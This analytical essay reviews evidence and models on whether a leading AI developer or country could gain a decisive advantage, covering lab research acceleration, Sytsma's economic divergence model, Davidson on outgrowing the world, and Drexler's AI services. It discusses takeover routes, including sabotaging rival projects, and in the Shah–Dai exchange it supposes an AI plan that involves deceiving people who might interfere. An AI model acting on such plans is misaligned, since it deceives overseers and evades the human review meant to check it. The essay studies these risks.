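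Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If that compute requirement fell as fast as the AIs' productivity rose, the threshold would return to 1. Much therefore depends on whether methods that work in small experiments also work in the largest models.

Training time also limits how fast a lead can grow. If a new model takes four months to train, a developer with a three-month lead can't finish one before its rival reaches the leader's current level. But Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs, and developers can improve the tools around a model without retraining it.

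Chips can also offset a lead in software. In Greenblatt's model, a leader whose AI doubles its research labour makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. A follower without that AI could match this pace with 2.3 times as many chips for experiments.

### How much AI speeds up research now

AI labs' own figures show a steep rise in their use of AI for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the company's computing power goes. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from using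 about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 in one summer. These figures measure how much work the companies give to AI, and research progress may not rise in proportion.

The same goes for code. Suppose coding takes half a researcher's time, and every result needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if AI made coding instant, the researcher could produce at most twice as many results. If a laboratory's code output rises much more than twofold, either the extra code adds less to research or it replaces some of the other work. In a discussion of this limit under a 2026 post by Thomas Kwa on the forum LessWrong, one participant said they could test more product ideas in code, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before.

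Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are hard to trust. Anthropic reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times among heavy users. In a discussion on *wunan's shortform*, however, a sceptic cited a controlled study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) later criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

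The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about this estimate.

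Outsiders can check only part of this. The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks its research methods would help its rivals. METR's result also surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

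Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have made researchers about ten times as fast. Training compute is still growing at roughly its old rate, so for overall progress to double, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers need to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but this is weak support because people judge their own speed-up poorly.

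Tadepalli attributes less of the acceleration to AI, because a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for those extra chips would cut AI's share from 80% to less than half. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but chips for experiments are a separate input. Tadepalli infers this increase in chips from Anthropic's incentives, so the redacted data could still contradict him.

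None of this establishes that Anthropic's lead is growing. If Anthropic kept up its doubled pace for a year while a rival stayed at the old pace, its lead would grow by a year of progress at the old pace. But the rival may have sped up too. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Other developers may be speeding up less, but METR also considered that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks.

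An explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising, so a doubled pace doesn't prove one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier 90% jump in the pace in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived and reinforcement learning increased. One new technique can therefore raise the growth rate without any feedback loop. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve, which may make acceleration harder to measure too.

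### How soon could AI take over the research?

Patel, a podcaster who until recently thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main evidence is mathematics, where AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI companies mostly need to know whether a method works, and can do without a deep theory of why.

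This is a good reply to Ord, but it doesn't solve the problem of limited chips. A computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a new training method may take a large experiment. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI could make many orders of magnitude of progress without more chips and data. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance of such an explosion at more than 50%.

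The value of being ahead today depends on when AI takes over AI research. If that happens in 2027 or 2028, developers will probably enter the feedback loop with roughly their present leads. If it happens around 2040, today's leader could fall behind in the intervening decade or more.

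## Can economic growth turn a lead into dominance?

A lead in AI could also grow through the wider economy, even if AI research speeds up only a little. Countries that use AI heavily become richer, and they can spend the extra income on chips and data centres that poorer rivals can't afford. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised pulled away from the rest. But such leads have not lasted. Sytsma notes that Britain lost its monopoly on machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors.

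To find out what would have to be different about AGI, Sytsma models a leading and a following economic bloc and works out when the gap in income per person between them closes and when it keeps growing. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if the gap keeps growing, however small it is now, so a large but shrinking lead does not qualify.

### A model of two blocs

Each bloc produces a single good from capital and labour, and AI can replace human workers in any job. Income per person is

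y = k^α × [X(1 + ηa)]^(1−α)

Here k is capital per person, X is the quality of the bloc's technology, a is the amount of AI labour per human worker, and η is the productivity of a unit of AI labour compared with a person. α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. The logarithmic income gap, Δy, is then

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Δ means the leader's value minus the follower's. κ is ln k, x is ln X, and z is ln(1 + ηa), which measures how widely the bloc has deployed AI. Because these are logarithms, doubling a gap squares the ratio between the blocs. If the gap keeps doubling, an income ratio of 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1.

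Three equations describe how the gaps change over time. The new variable, h, is the capacity of the hardware available to run AI.

d(Δx)/dt = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | Rate at which a technology gap closes (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
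| λz | Rate at which a deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Rate at which a hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deployment improves technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

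If nothing else affected it, a technology gap with a λx of −0.14 would halve in about five years as the follower copied the leader. The other terms can offset this, because a leader with better technology finds more uses for AI, learns from running it, and earns money to buy more hardware. The first equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps because the leader learns only from AI that it runs.

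The last piece is ordinary capital, such as factories. If it adjusts quickly, investment follows productivity at once and Δy is simply Δx + Δz, or Δx + Δh when hardware is scarce. If it adjusts slowly, the capital gap moves towards the income gap at the rate at which capital wears out, δ, which is 7% to 12% a year:

d(Δκ)/dt = δ(Δy − Δκ)

The productivity of AI labour, η, does not appear in any of the equations for the gaps, so whether the leader pulls away does not depend on whether a unit of AI labour does the work of one person or 16.

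### Growing apart without an intelligence explosion

The most interesting cases are those in which λx is negative, so that a technology gap would close if nothing else sustained it. Suppose hardware is plentiful. A technology gap of Δx raises deployment until the gains balance the erosion, at Δz = ρΔx ÷ |λz|. The extra deployment then adds βρΔx ÷ |λz| a year to the technology gap, while copying removes |λx|Δx. The gap grows if the additions exceed the losses, which means

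βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this loop the "development flywheel". It stalls when the leader runs short of hardware, because better technology can't increase deployment if there are no chips to run it on. The leader can still use its higher income to buy more hardware, run more AI and learn more. In that case, the gap grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Slow capital delays the growth in both cases but doesn't change either inequality. The table applies both inequalities to three of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios. In each one, he assumes that all three gaps close at the same rate.

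| Scenario | λx, λz, λh | β | ρ | μ | Ample hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 > 0.04: grows | 0.09 > 0.02: grows |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225: grows | 0.01 < 0.015: closes |
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.0625: closes | 0.0005 < 0.06: closes |

In the flywheel scenario, the gap eventually doubles about once a year if hardware is ample, and every four and a half years if it is scarce. In the "stable gap" scenario, only a hardware shortage keeps the leader from pulling away, and even then the gap takes about 30 years to halve. A shortage that slows both blocs can therefore protect the follower, unless the leader can afford to overcome it.

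Sytsma chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanisms, and he says β and ρ have no empirical precedent. A β of 0.9 is very high. It means a leader with 10% more AI in use than its rival would gain roughly another 9% in technology every year from the extra experience alone.

The model also assumes that the leader starts ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, although different countries might lead in each. With the flywheel values and ample hardware, the lead that grows is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. Suppose one bloc's technology is 35% better (a log gap of 0.3), but the other bloc has deployed 49% more labour per person, counting both AI and human labour (a log gap of 0.4 the other way). The sum favours the bloc with the worse technology, which would overtake its rival and then pull away, even if the rival had reached AGI first.

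*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates China and the United States and reaches a similar conclusion. In the simulation, the United States stays ahead as long as AI only helps people work. Once AI agents produce things independently, growth depends mostly on how many agents a country has and how capable they are, and China can narrow the gap or even take the lead.

### How often the leader pulls away

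Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. In each of the eight combinations, the system tended back towards parity in about 20% to 24% of runs. The leader became at least 100 times as rich per person within 20 years in 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slowly adjusting capital, and in 62% of runs with a 24-month head start and quickly adjusting capital.

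These figures depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, especially the range for λx, so they don't show that the leader in AGI has a roughly even chance of becoming overwhelmingly rich. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of draws are positive, which means that a technology gap reinforces itself. Since λz is always negative, λxλz is then negative too, and βρ automatically exceeds it. Much the same happens with scarce hardware. Well over half the runs therefore diverge by assumption. If he had drawn λx from −0.30 to 0.10 instead, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive.

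Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx. The other 82 were about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx. In 80 of those 82, the leader's reinvestment in hardware drove the gap. The development flywheel drove it alone in only two, because growing deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage. In this model, economic feedback can therefore produce extreme dominance without self-reinforcing technology, but it rarely does so within 20 years.

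The diverging runs that fell short of a hundredfold gap had an average income ratio of only 1.3 after 20 years. By comparison, the United States is already about 2.7 times as rich per person as China, according to figures in Forethought's essay about whether one country could outgrow the world.

The upper limit of 0.5 for λx comes from Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research. Sytsma starts with software that doubles every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year, and supposes that automation makes progress four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying by the follower:

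0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

This calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research, but a follower a few months behind would soon do the same. It also doesn't quite measure λx. If the leader's technology improves at a constant faster rate, the logarithmic gap grows by the same amount every year, but the model multiplies λx by the gap, so a wider gap grows faster. The two growth rates match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the model overstates the gap's growth.

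The head starts are also large. With average values and fast capital, a 24-month head start would make the leader about seven times as rich as the follower, before accounting for any feedback or erosion.

For a leader to become 100 times as rich as a follower in 20 years from an equal start, its income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated that by 2045, economies where AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce could grow at least 25 points a year faster than economies that used AI only as a tool. A hundredfold gap would therefore require something like full automation of research in one bloc and very little in the other for two decades. In a model of catch-up growth by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, a fully automated economy eventually grows about 18% a year. At that rate, the leader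 would be only 27 times as rich after 20 years, even if the follower didn't grow.

Some of the model's simplifications also favour divergence. Sytsma acknowledges that a follower might catch up faster when it is further behind, since there is more to copy. In that case, the gap would grow towards a very large but finite size. He also shows that when people are still doing much of the work, extra AI adds less to output and the feedback is weaker. His model has no trade in goods between the blocs and no third countries or alliances. He says trade could widen or narrow the gap.

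### What the follower could do

Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years. A follower would have some time to respond, and he tested two policies that begin when the leader is already five times as rich as the follower. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and obstructs its data centre construction. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

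When the gap came from economic feedback alone, the strongest version of denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases, and the weakest in 30%. When technology also reinforced itself, even the strongest version prevented the gap in only 12% of cases and delayed it by about 1.3 years in the rest. Containment prevented the gap in no more than 19% of cases with economic feedback alone, and no more than 1% with self-reinforcing technology.

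The policies did poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because of how Sytsma defined them. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but positive draws of λx run up to 0.50, so the policy brings λx below zero in only about one in eight of those draws. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would have done better.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this better for self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if it began early. When economic feedback alone drove the gap, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, so a follower could make up for some delay by acting more forcefully. But it would need to control something the leader couldn't quickly replace.

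### A leading bloc can contain many companies

Sytsma models the leader as a whole economy and assumes competitive markets within each bloc. A decisive economic advantage, like a decisive strategic one, therefore doesn't require a single AGI project. If the model is right, living in the leading bloc matters a great deal, but we can't use the model to judge whether that bloc should have one AI supplier or ten.

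The income gap is also measured per person, so it doesn't account for the leader's population. If ten million people became 100 times as rich per person as a billion others, the two groups would have the same total output. To dominate the world economy, a country needs a large share of total output, which is the subject of Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought.

Davidson, who co-wrote the work on automated AI research, argues that growth might keep accelerating after AGI, because a country could use its output to build AI systems and robots, whose labour would produce more output. As with AI capability, a fixed lead in time would then become an ever larger gap. Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's and both grow 3% a year. The follower is then 14 years behind. If growth accelerates until output doubles every two years and the follower is still 14 years behind, the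 leader's economy will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. The argument depends on this acceleration, and Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. It could then refuse to trade, or threaten to refuse in order to get terms that preserved its lead.

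Davidson thinks an AI leader might reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and a similar eightfold rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to just over 70%. The precedent is weak because Britain's rise took 400 years and still left it with less than a tenth of world output. A bloc of countries could start closer to the threshold. On Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. Their share would fall below half if any member left.

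The members of such a bloc would also have reason to distrust one another. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

No country makes everything it needs. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its current level. A leading country might accept this loss if its economy were doubling every few months and could soon recover, or it might gradually reduce its dependence on trade.

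### Can the leader stop others from copying?

Davidson regards copying as the most serious objection. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technology that already existed. He says that even OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier for others to build. The economist Phil Trammell, interviewed in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, discusses why poor countries could stop catching up with rich ones, so past experience may not be a reliable guide.

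AI products already spread quickly. Coefficient Giving observes that the latest models reach poor countries soon after their release, but people in richer countries use them far more. Anthropic (2025) found that Singapore's use of Claude was 4.6 times what would be expected from its population and Canada's was 2.9 times, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. These figures suggest that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but they don't show that the countries that develop it will pull away from all others, since Singapore and Canada both import Claude.

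An American AI company would also have strong reasons to sell abroad, because AI is worth more in combination with workers and factories, and most of those are outside the United States. In Forethought's example, American AI tells German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. The robots are then in Germany, where other firms can study them and the government can tax what they produce. The Germans might keep most of the gains if several American AI companies compete for the work, but a single company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains itself.

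Each sale makes both firms richer, but it also spreads knowledge that helps Germany catch up. To preserve the national lead, the US government would have to block sales that raise American income in the short run. Davidson therefore thinks the leader would have to try hard to outgrow the rest of the world. A group that had seized power might try this, or a bloc of allies that extended today's controls on chip exports. The attempt would make the whole world poorer for a time, including the leader, but would give the leader a larger share later.

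In the discussion below the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo argued that the leader wouldn't need to try so hard, because human copying would be too slow. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention. But Kokotajlo was imagining rivals with no comparable AI for months or years, while Davidson was imagining rivals who could build or buy it.

Davidson accepts that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might amount to about a millionfold advantage in effective compute, and that German engineers with AI six months out of date might be too slow. But Germany would get AI about as good as the leader's once the explosion ended. The outcome depends on how much physical industry the leader has built by then. Kokotajlo expects factories and robots to multiply so fast that the leader could already have more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity. Davidson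 thinks it is hard to know whether that capacity could double in under three months so early on.

### From wealth to power

A country could be far richer than its rivals and still be unable to dominate them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the US economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and the United States can't dominate either. Davidson replied that such rapid growth would probably also bring the technology to disable a rival's nuclear forces. He conceded that this was speculative and that the essay should have addressed it.

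A country might also make a temporary economic lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country with 90% of world output claims 90% of the energy and materials in the rest of the solar system. When it reaches the limits of technology and other countries catch up, it will still have 90% of those resources. But rivals could foresee this and try to claim their share early, and Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of what is in space.

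### Could one company outgrow the world?

It would be easier for a single company than for a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals, because a country's competing companies would each be tempted to make the sale before another did. This is an advantage of central control, although a government with effective export controls could achieve something similar.

The company's main difficulty would be accumulating physical capital fast enough. Suppose it has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of factories and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, which is far too much to buy. If the company expects to keep its monopoly for another nine months, its capital has to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's in that time, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that physical capital would take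 about a year to double soon after AGI.

He later decided that this comparison was too pessimistic, because the company could use the better AI it would have at the end of a software explosion. In the comments below the Forethought essay, he suggested that the most plausible route might start with a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that double in number every month. To reach $400 trillion in six months, the company would need between ten and eleven doublings, so growth would have to speed up enough to average one doubling every two and a half weeks.

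The company would also depend on others, such as ASML, which could refuse a poor offer and wait six months to deal with the second-place company. Kokotajlo thought the company could buy ASML, hack it or hire away its suppliers, but Davidson expected any workaround to take many months, since much of ASML's knowledge is on computers with no internet connection or in its employees' heads. He thought the company's best chance was to sabotage other AI projects for years, which would leave ASML with nobody else to wait for, but he would still bet against the company. The government would also have strong reasons to step in, because the company's factories could make weapons too.

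## Can a collection of AI services do everything a single AGI could?

A developer could outgrow its rivals with thousands of specialised programs instead of a single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that this is also the more natural route to very capable AI. He disputes two reasons many people had for expecting AGI agents. One was that AI able to improve itself would almost unavoidably become such an agent, and the other was that the agent would be so valuable that somebody was bound to build it.

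He uses "AGI agent" to mean a single autonomous system that rewrites itself, gives itself whatever abilities it lacks, and pursues goals in the world. That definition is much narrower than "AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can", and some of the later disagreement comes from critics who had a looser idea of an agent.

### Where the generality comes from

Drexler starts from the tasks people want AI to do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. People care how well and how reliably AI does these tasks, and at what cost. None of the tasks requires every ability, so a system that drives a car doesn't need the ability to write a symphony.

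A fixed set of services would fall short of AGI, because people keep wanting new things. Drexler therefore includes a service that builds other services. When no existing system can meet a request, this service would work out what the customer needs, design, train, test and release a new system, and improve it in response to feedback. Drexler pictures the range of possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles. A translation program is a small tile, and the service that builds services is a very large one, although it responds more slowly and needs fuller instructions. Together the tiles cover the floor, so the "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services amounts to the "general" in AGI. Another service could act as a single point of contact, so customers might not notice that they were dealing with a collection of services.

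A collection of services could also produce an intelligence explosion. Before an AI could turn itself into a superintelligence, it would have to be good at AI research, and its developers could use that skill in their ordinary research first. One program might design new models, another prepare training data, and a third test the results. Each new generation of models would improve all three programs, so progress could keep accelerating without any program rewriting itself. Eth and Davidson's growth model depends only on the total amount of research the AIs do, so it applies to such a collection as well as to a single agent.

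If services can do all this, an AGI agent has little left to add, which is why Drexler rates its marginal value so low. This conclusion is partly true by definition, because if the services include building any service that somebody needs, they can do anything an AGI could. The real dispute is about speed, cost and quality. An AGI could still be worth much more than the services if it did in an hour what took them a month, or did it at a tenth of the cost. Drexler expects the services to have the advantage, because developers who optimise a system for one task strip out whatever the task doesn't need.

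### Designing a spacecraft both ways

Suppose a space agency wants a probe to map an icy moon. The table follows Drexler's outline of how AI might carry out engineering design.

| Stage | One AGI agent | A collection of services |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | The agent talks to the agency's staff and forms its own idea of what they want | A conversational service turns their remarks and sketches into an informal description |
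| Set the requirements | The agent settles them internally | Another service writes technical specifications, which the staff can correct |
| Find a design | The agent draws on its own knowledge of engineering | Services propose designs, simulate them and score them, starting from a library of earlier work |
| Fill a gap in expertise | The agent teaches itself about batteries in extreme cold | A development service trains a new battery simulator |
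| Choose | The agent recommends a design, or starts to build it | Rival services criticise the best designs, and people pick one |

Drexler argues that a single AGI would have to do the same work as a collection of AI services. Putting the work inside one agent hides the stages but doesn't remove any of them. Human engineers divide up design in much the same way as the services would. In his later essay for AI Prospects, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler observes that their spacecraft reach the Moon even though nobody understands everything about them and no single agent controls the whole project.

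A divided organisation can design a spacecraft, but that doesn't prove division is the best arrangement for AI. Human engineers have to specialise because no one could learn all the necessary subjects in a lifetime.

Division also has a cost, because the parts of a spacecraft affect one another. A heavier camera needs a stronger frame and more fuel, and the extra fuel needs a larger tank. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each added kilogram requires another 0.4 kg elsewhere. A camera that is 1 kg heavier then adds 0.4 kg of frame, fuel and tank, which need another 0.16 kg of support, and so on, up to a total of

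1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 kg

If the services pass the design from one to the next and each allows for the latest changes, they come within about 1% of this total in five rounds. If each kilogram required another 0.9 kg, the total would be 10 kg and they would need 44 rounds. The extra rounds hardly matter if each takes a second, but if a person has to take a day to approve each one, the design takes about six weeks instead of five days.

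The services do well when the parts of a job are loosely connected or when people don't need to check every exchange. Drexler thinks the parts of most large jobs are loosely connected. The day-to-day work of a chemist at a chemical company, for example, has little to do with that of the finance department. Drexler also regards human checks as part of the product, since the purpose of a design is to give people what they want. *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes a review by Peter McCluskey, who considered a project to cure cancer in which people check that each subtask is compatible with human welfare. He guessed the checks might delay a cure by hours to months. He hadn't thought of a realistic case in which such a delay would give people a strong incentive to use an AGI agent instead, but he found the cancer project close enough to be unsettling.

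### Pooled experience favours large developers

Although Drexler argues against building one agent, he expects learning to be highly centralised. His example is a fleet of self-driving cars whose developer pools the experience of every car. The developer can test an improved driving system before release and then download it to every car, whereas a human driver can pass on a skill only by teaching it. When Drexler wrote his report, Tesla was making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. He thought cars that learned only from their own experience could not compete.

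This gives the company with the most cars an advantage. Suppose one company has a million cars, another has 10,000, and a certain fault appears once in every ten million days of driving. The larger company will typically encounter the fault after about ten days, and the smaller one after nearly three years. If each company corrects the fault as soon as one car encounters it, the chance that a particular car will be the one is one in a million in the larger fleet and one in 10,000 in the smaller.

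Drexler limits this argument to agents that share similar tasks. A car company with a huge amount of driving data has no head start in chemistry. Pooled learning could therefore lead to a dominant company in each field without one company dominating them all.

Policy could also affect how concentrated AI becomes. A government might want to keep strong capabilities in one place to control them more easily, or to divide complementary capabilities among several organisations so that they depend on one another and have to be open about their work. Drexler thinks services are compatible with either policy. Cotton-Barratt's sympathetic guide, *how and why to read drexler on ai* (2026), lists important questions that Drexler says little about. One is how concentrated the economy will become if models grow so large that only a few companies can afford to compete. Another is when people would still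 want agents, even if they had plenty of other powerful AI.

### Would someone build an AGI to get in first?

One answer to Cotton-Barratt's question about agents is that somebody might want to take over the world. Drexler accepts that people will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, because good AI services would make agents easier to build. He hopes the rest of the world will have used its own services to prepare. Teams of AI systems could invent attacks and defences and test them against each other in simulations that deliberately favour the attacker. Governments could then deploy the best defences, with far more resources than any attacker would have, and watch for physical signs of an attack. He argues that a superintelligent agent with hostile goals could not seize control of a world prepared in this way.

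The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised the report in 2019, discussed this plan with the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai asked where the time to prepare would come from. As soon as the services existed, somebody could combine them into an AGI or use them to design one. If that AGI could take over before the defences were ready, that would be a compelling reason to build it. An AGI might add almost nothing to what services can do for a hospital or a factory and still be extremely valuable to someone who wanted power over everybody else.

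Shah thought Drexler would answer that such an AGI could not take over, because it would not be much more capable than the services its opponents had. Shah was unsure of this, because unified agents seemed to him to work better. He also conceded that someone might try to take over with services alone, and might succeed. As he understood the report, Drexler was arguing only about accidents with AGI, not deliberate misuse of AI.

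Dai replied that if an AGI were only slightly more capable than the services, ordinary police and armies with good AI could deal with it, and Drexler wouldn't need to propose special defences. Dai guessed that Drexler was relying on a delay between services and AGI agents, because Drexler says that agents require conceptual breakthroughs and services don't. But most of Drexler's arguments suggest only that AGI agents would not come before services, and give little reason to expect a long gap between them.

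Shah suggested that long-term planning might be the hard part, since the AI methods of the time produced systems that pursued short-term results. People could still combine limited services to carry out long projects. One service might think for an hour and produce a plan, and another might carry out the next step of whatever plan it received. Dai objected that a planner asked to cure cancer could still produce a plan that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah agreed, but he thought dangerous aims would be easier to deal with in a plan than in the planner, though he couldn't say exactly why. People could read the plan and reject it, but Dai had in mind a developer in a hurry who had removed that check. Shah finally agreed that the delay from human review was important and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

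Shah's main reply is good if the opponents have comparable services, but they might not. Another reader of Drexler's work imagined that the United States secretly made a large advance in computer chips. It might then be the only country able to run the best services, even if the software leaked, and it could use them to dominate others without building an AGI. The opportunity for a takeover therefore comes mainly from unequal access to AI. Joining the services into one agent increases that opportunity only if the agent works better or faster than the separate services.

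A single AGI might act faster than a collection of AI services because it wouldn't have to wait for human decisions. Drexler replies that people can settle a strategy in advance and leave the rapid responses to machines. For example, the United States has planned its nuclear strategy over decades, but the plans allow for a very quick counterattack. His reply seems right for attacks that somebody has foreseen. He thinks surprises that demand a completely new strategy at superhuman speed would be rare, but an attacker would look for that kind of surprise.

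Drexler's defences would also need considerable central organisation. Somebody would have to monitor any group that might be able to build dangerous equipment, and have enough power to stop it. He calls these security services impartial but does not say who would run them. A world with hundreds of AI suppliers might still need a single security authority, or a very close agreement among the major powers.

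### Do unified systems work better?

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For instance, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do. But he doubted that services would become fully general before agents did. He expected the first strongly superhuman AGI to be a unified agent with open-ended goals, like a human.

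Ngo thought that if Drexler's services were very powerful, each would be hard to make safe, and if they were weaker, they would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. Many tasks also don't divide neatly. For example, to write his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of them, which he had formed from essays and conversations and kept revising as he wrote. It is hard to see how a service that understood the ideas could pass that impression to another service that wrote the comments.

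Ngo objects to requiring people to specify, or at least understand, the role of each part of an AI system. This requirement makes the system less competitive if training can find a better division of labour than people can. He doesn't claim that an AGI would have no parts, but without the requirement, the term "service" becomes so broad that each lobe of the human brain might count as one.

He also points out that people use most of the same mental abilities for most of what they do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 services each need a general understanding of language, which costs $90 million to train, and a special skill, which costs $10 million. Training every service separately would cost $10 billion, but sharing the language training would reduce the total to $1.09 billion. Ngo concludes that it would be more efficient to unify such services in a single system.

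A hundred separate services could make the same saving without being a single agent, by all calling on one language system. Drexler expects services to reuse components this way. But all 100 would then depend on whoever supplied the language system, so the saving still favours supplying that component centrally.

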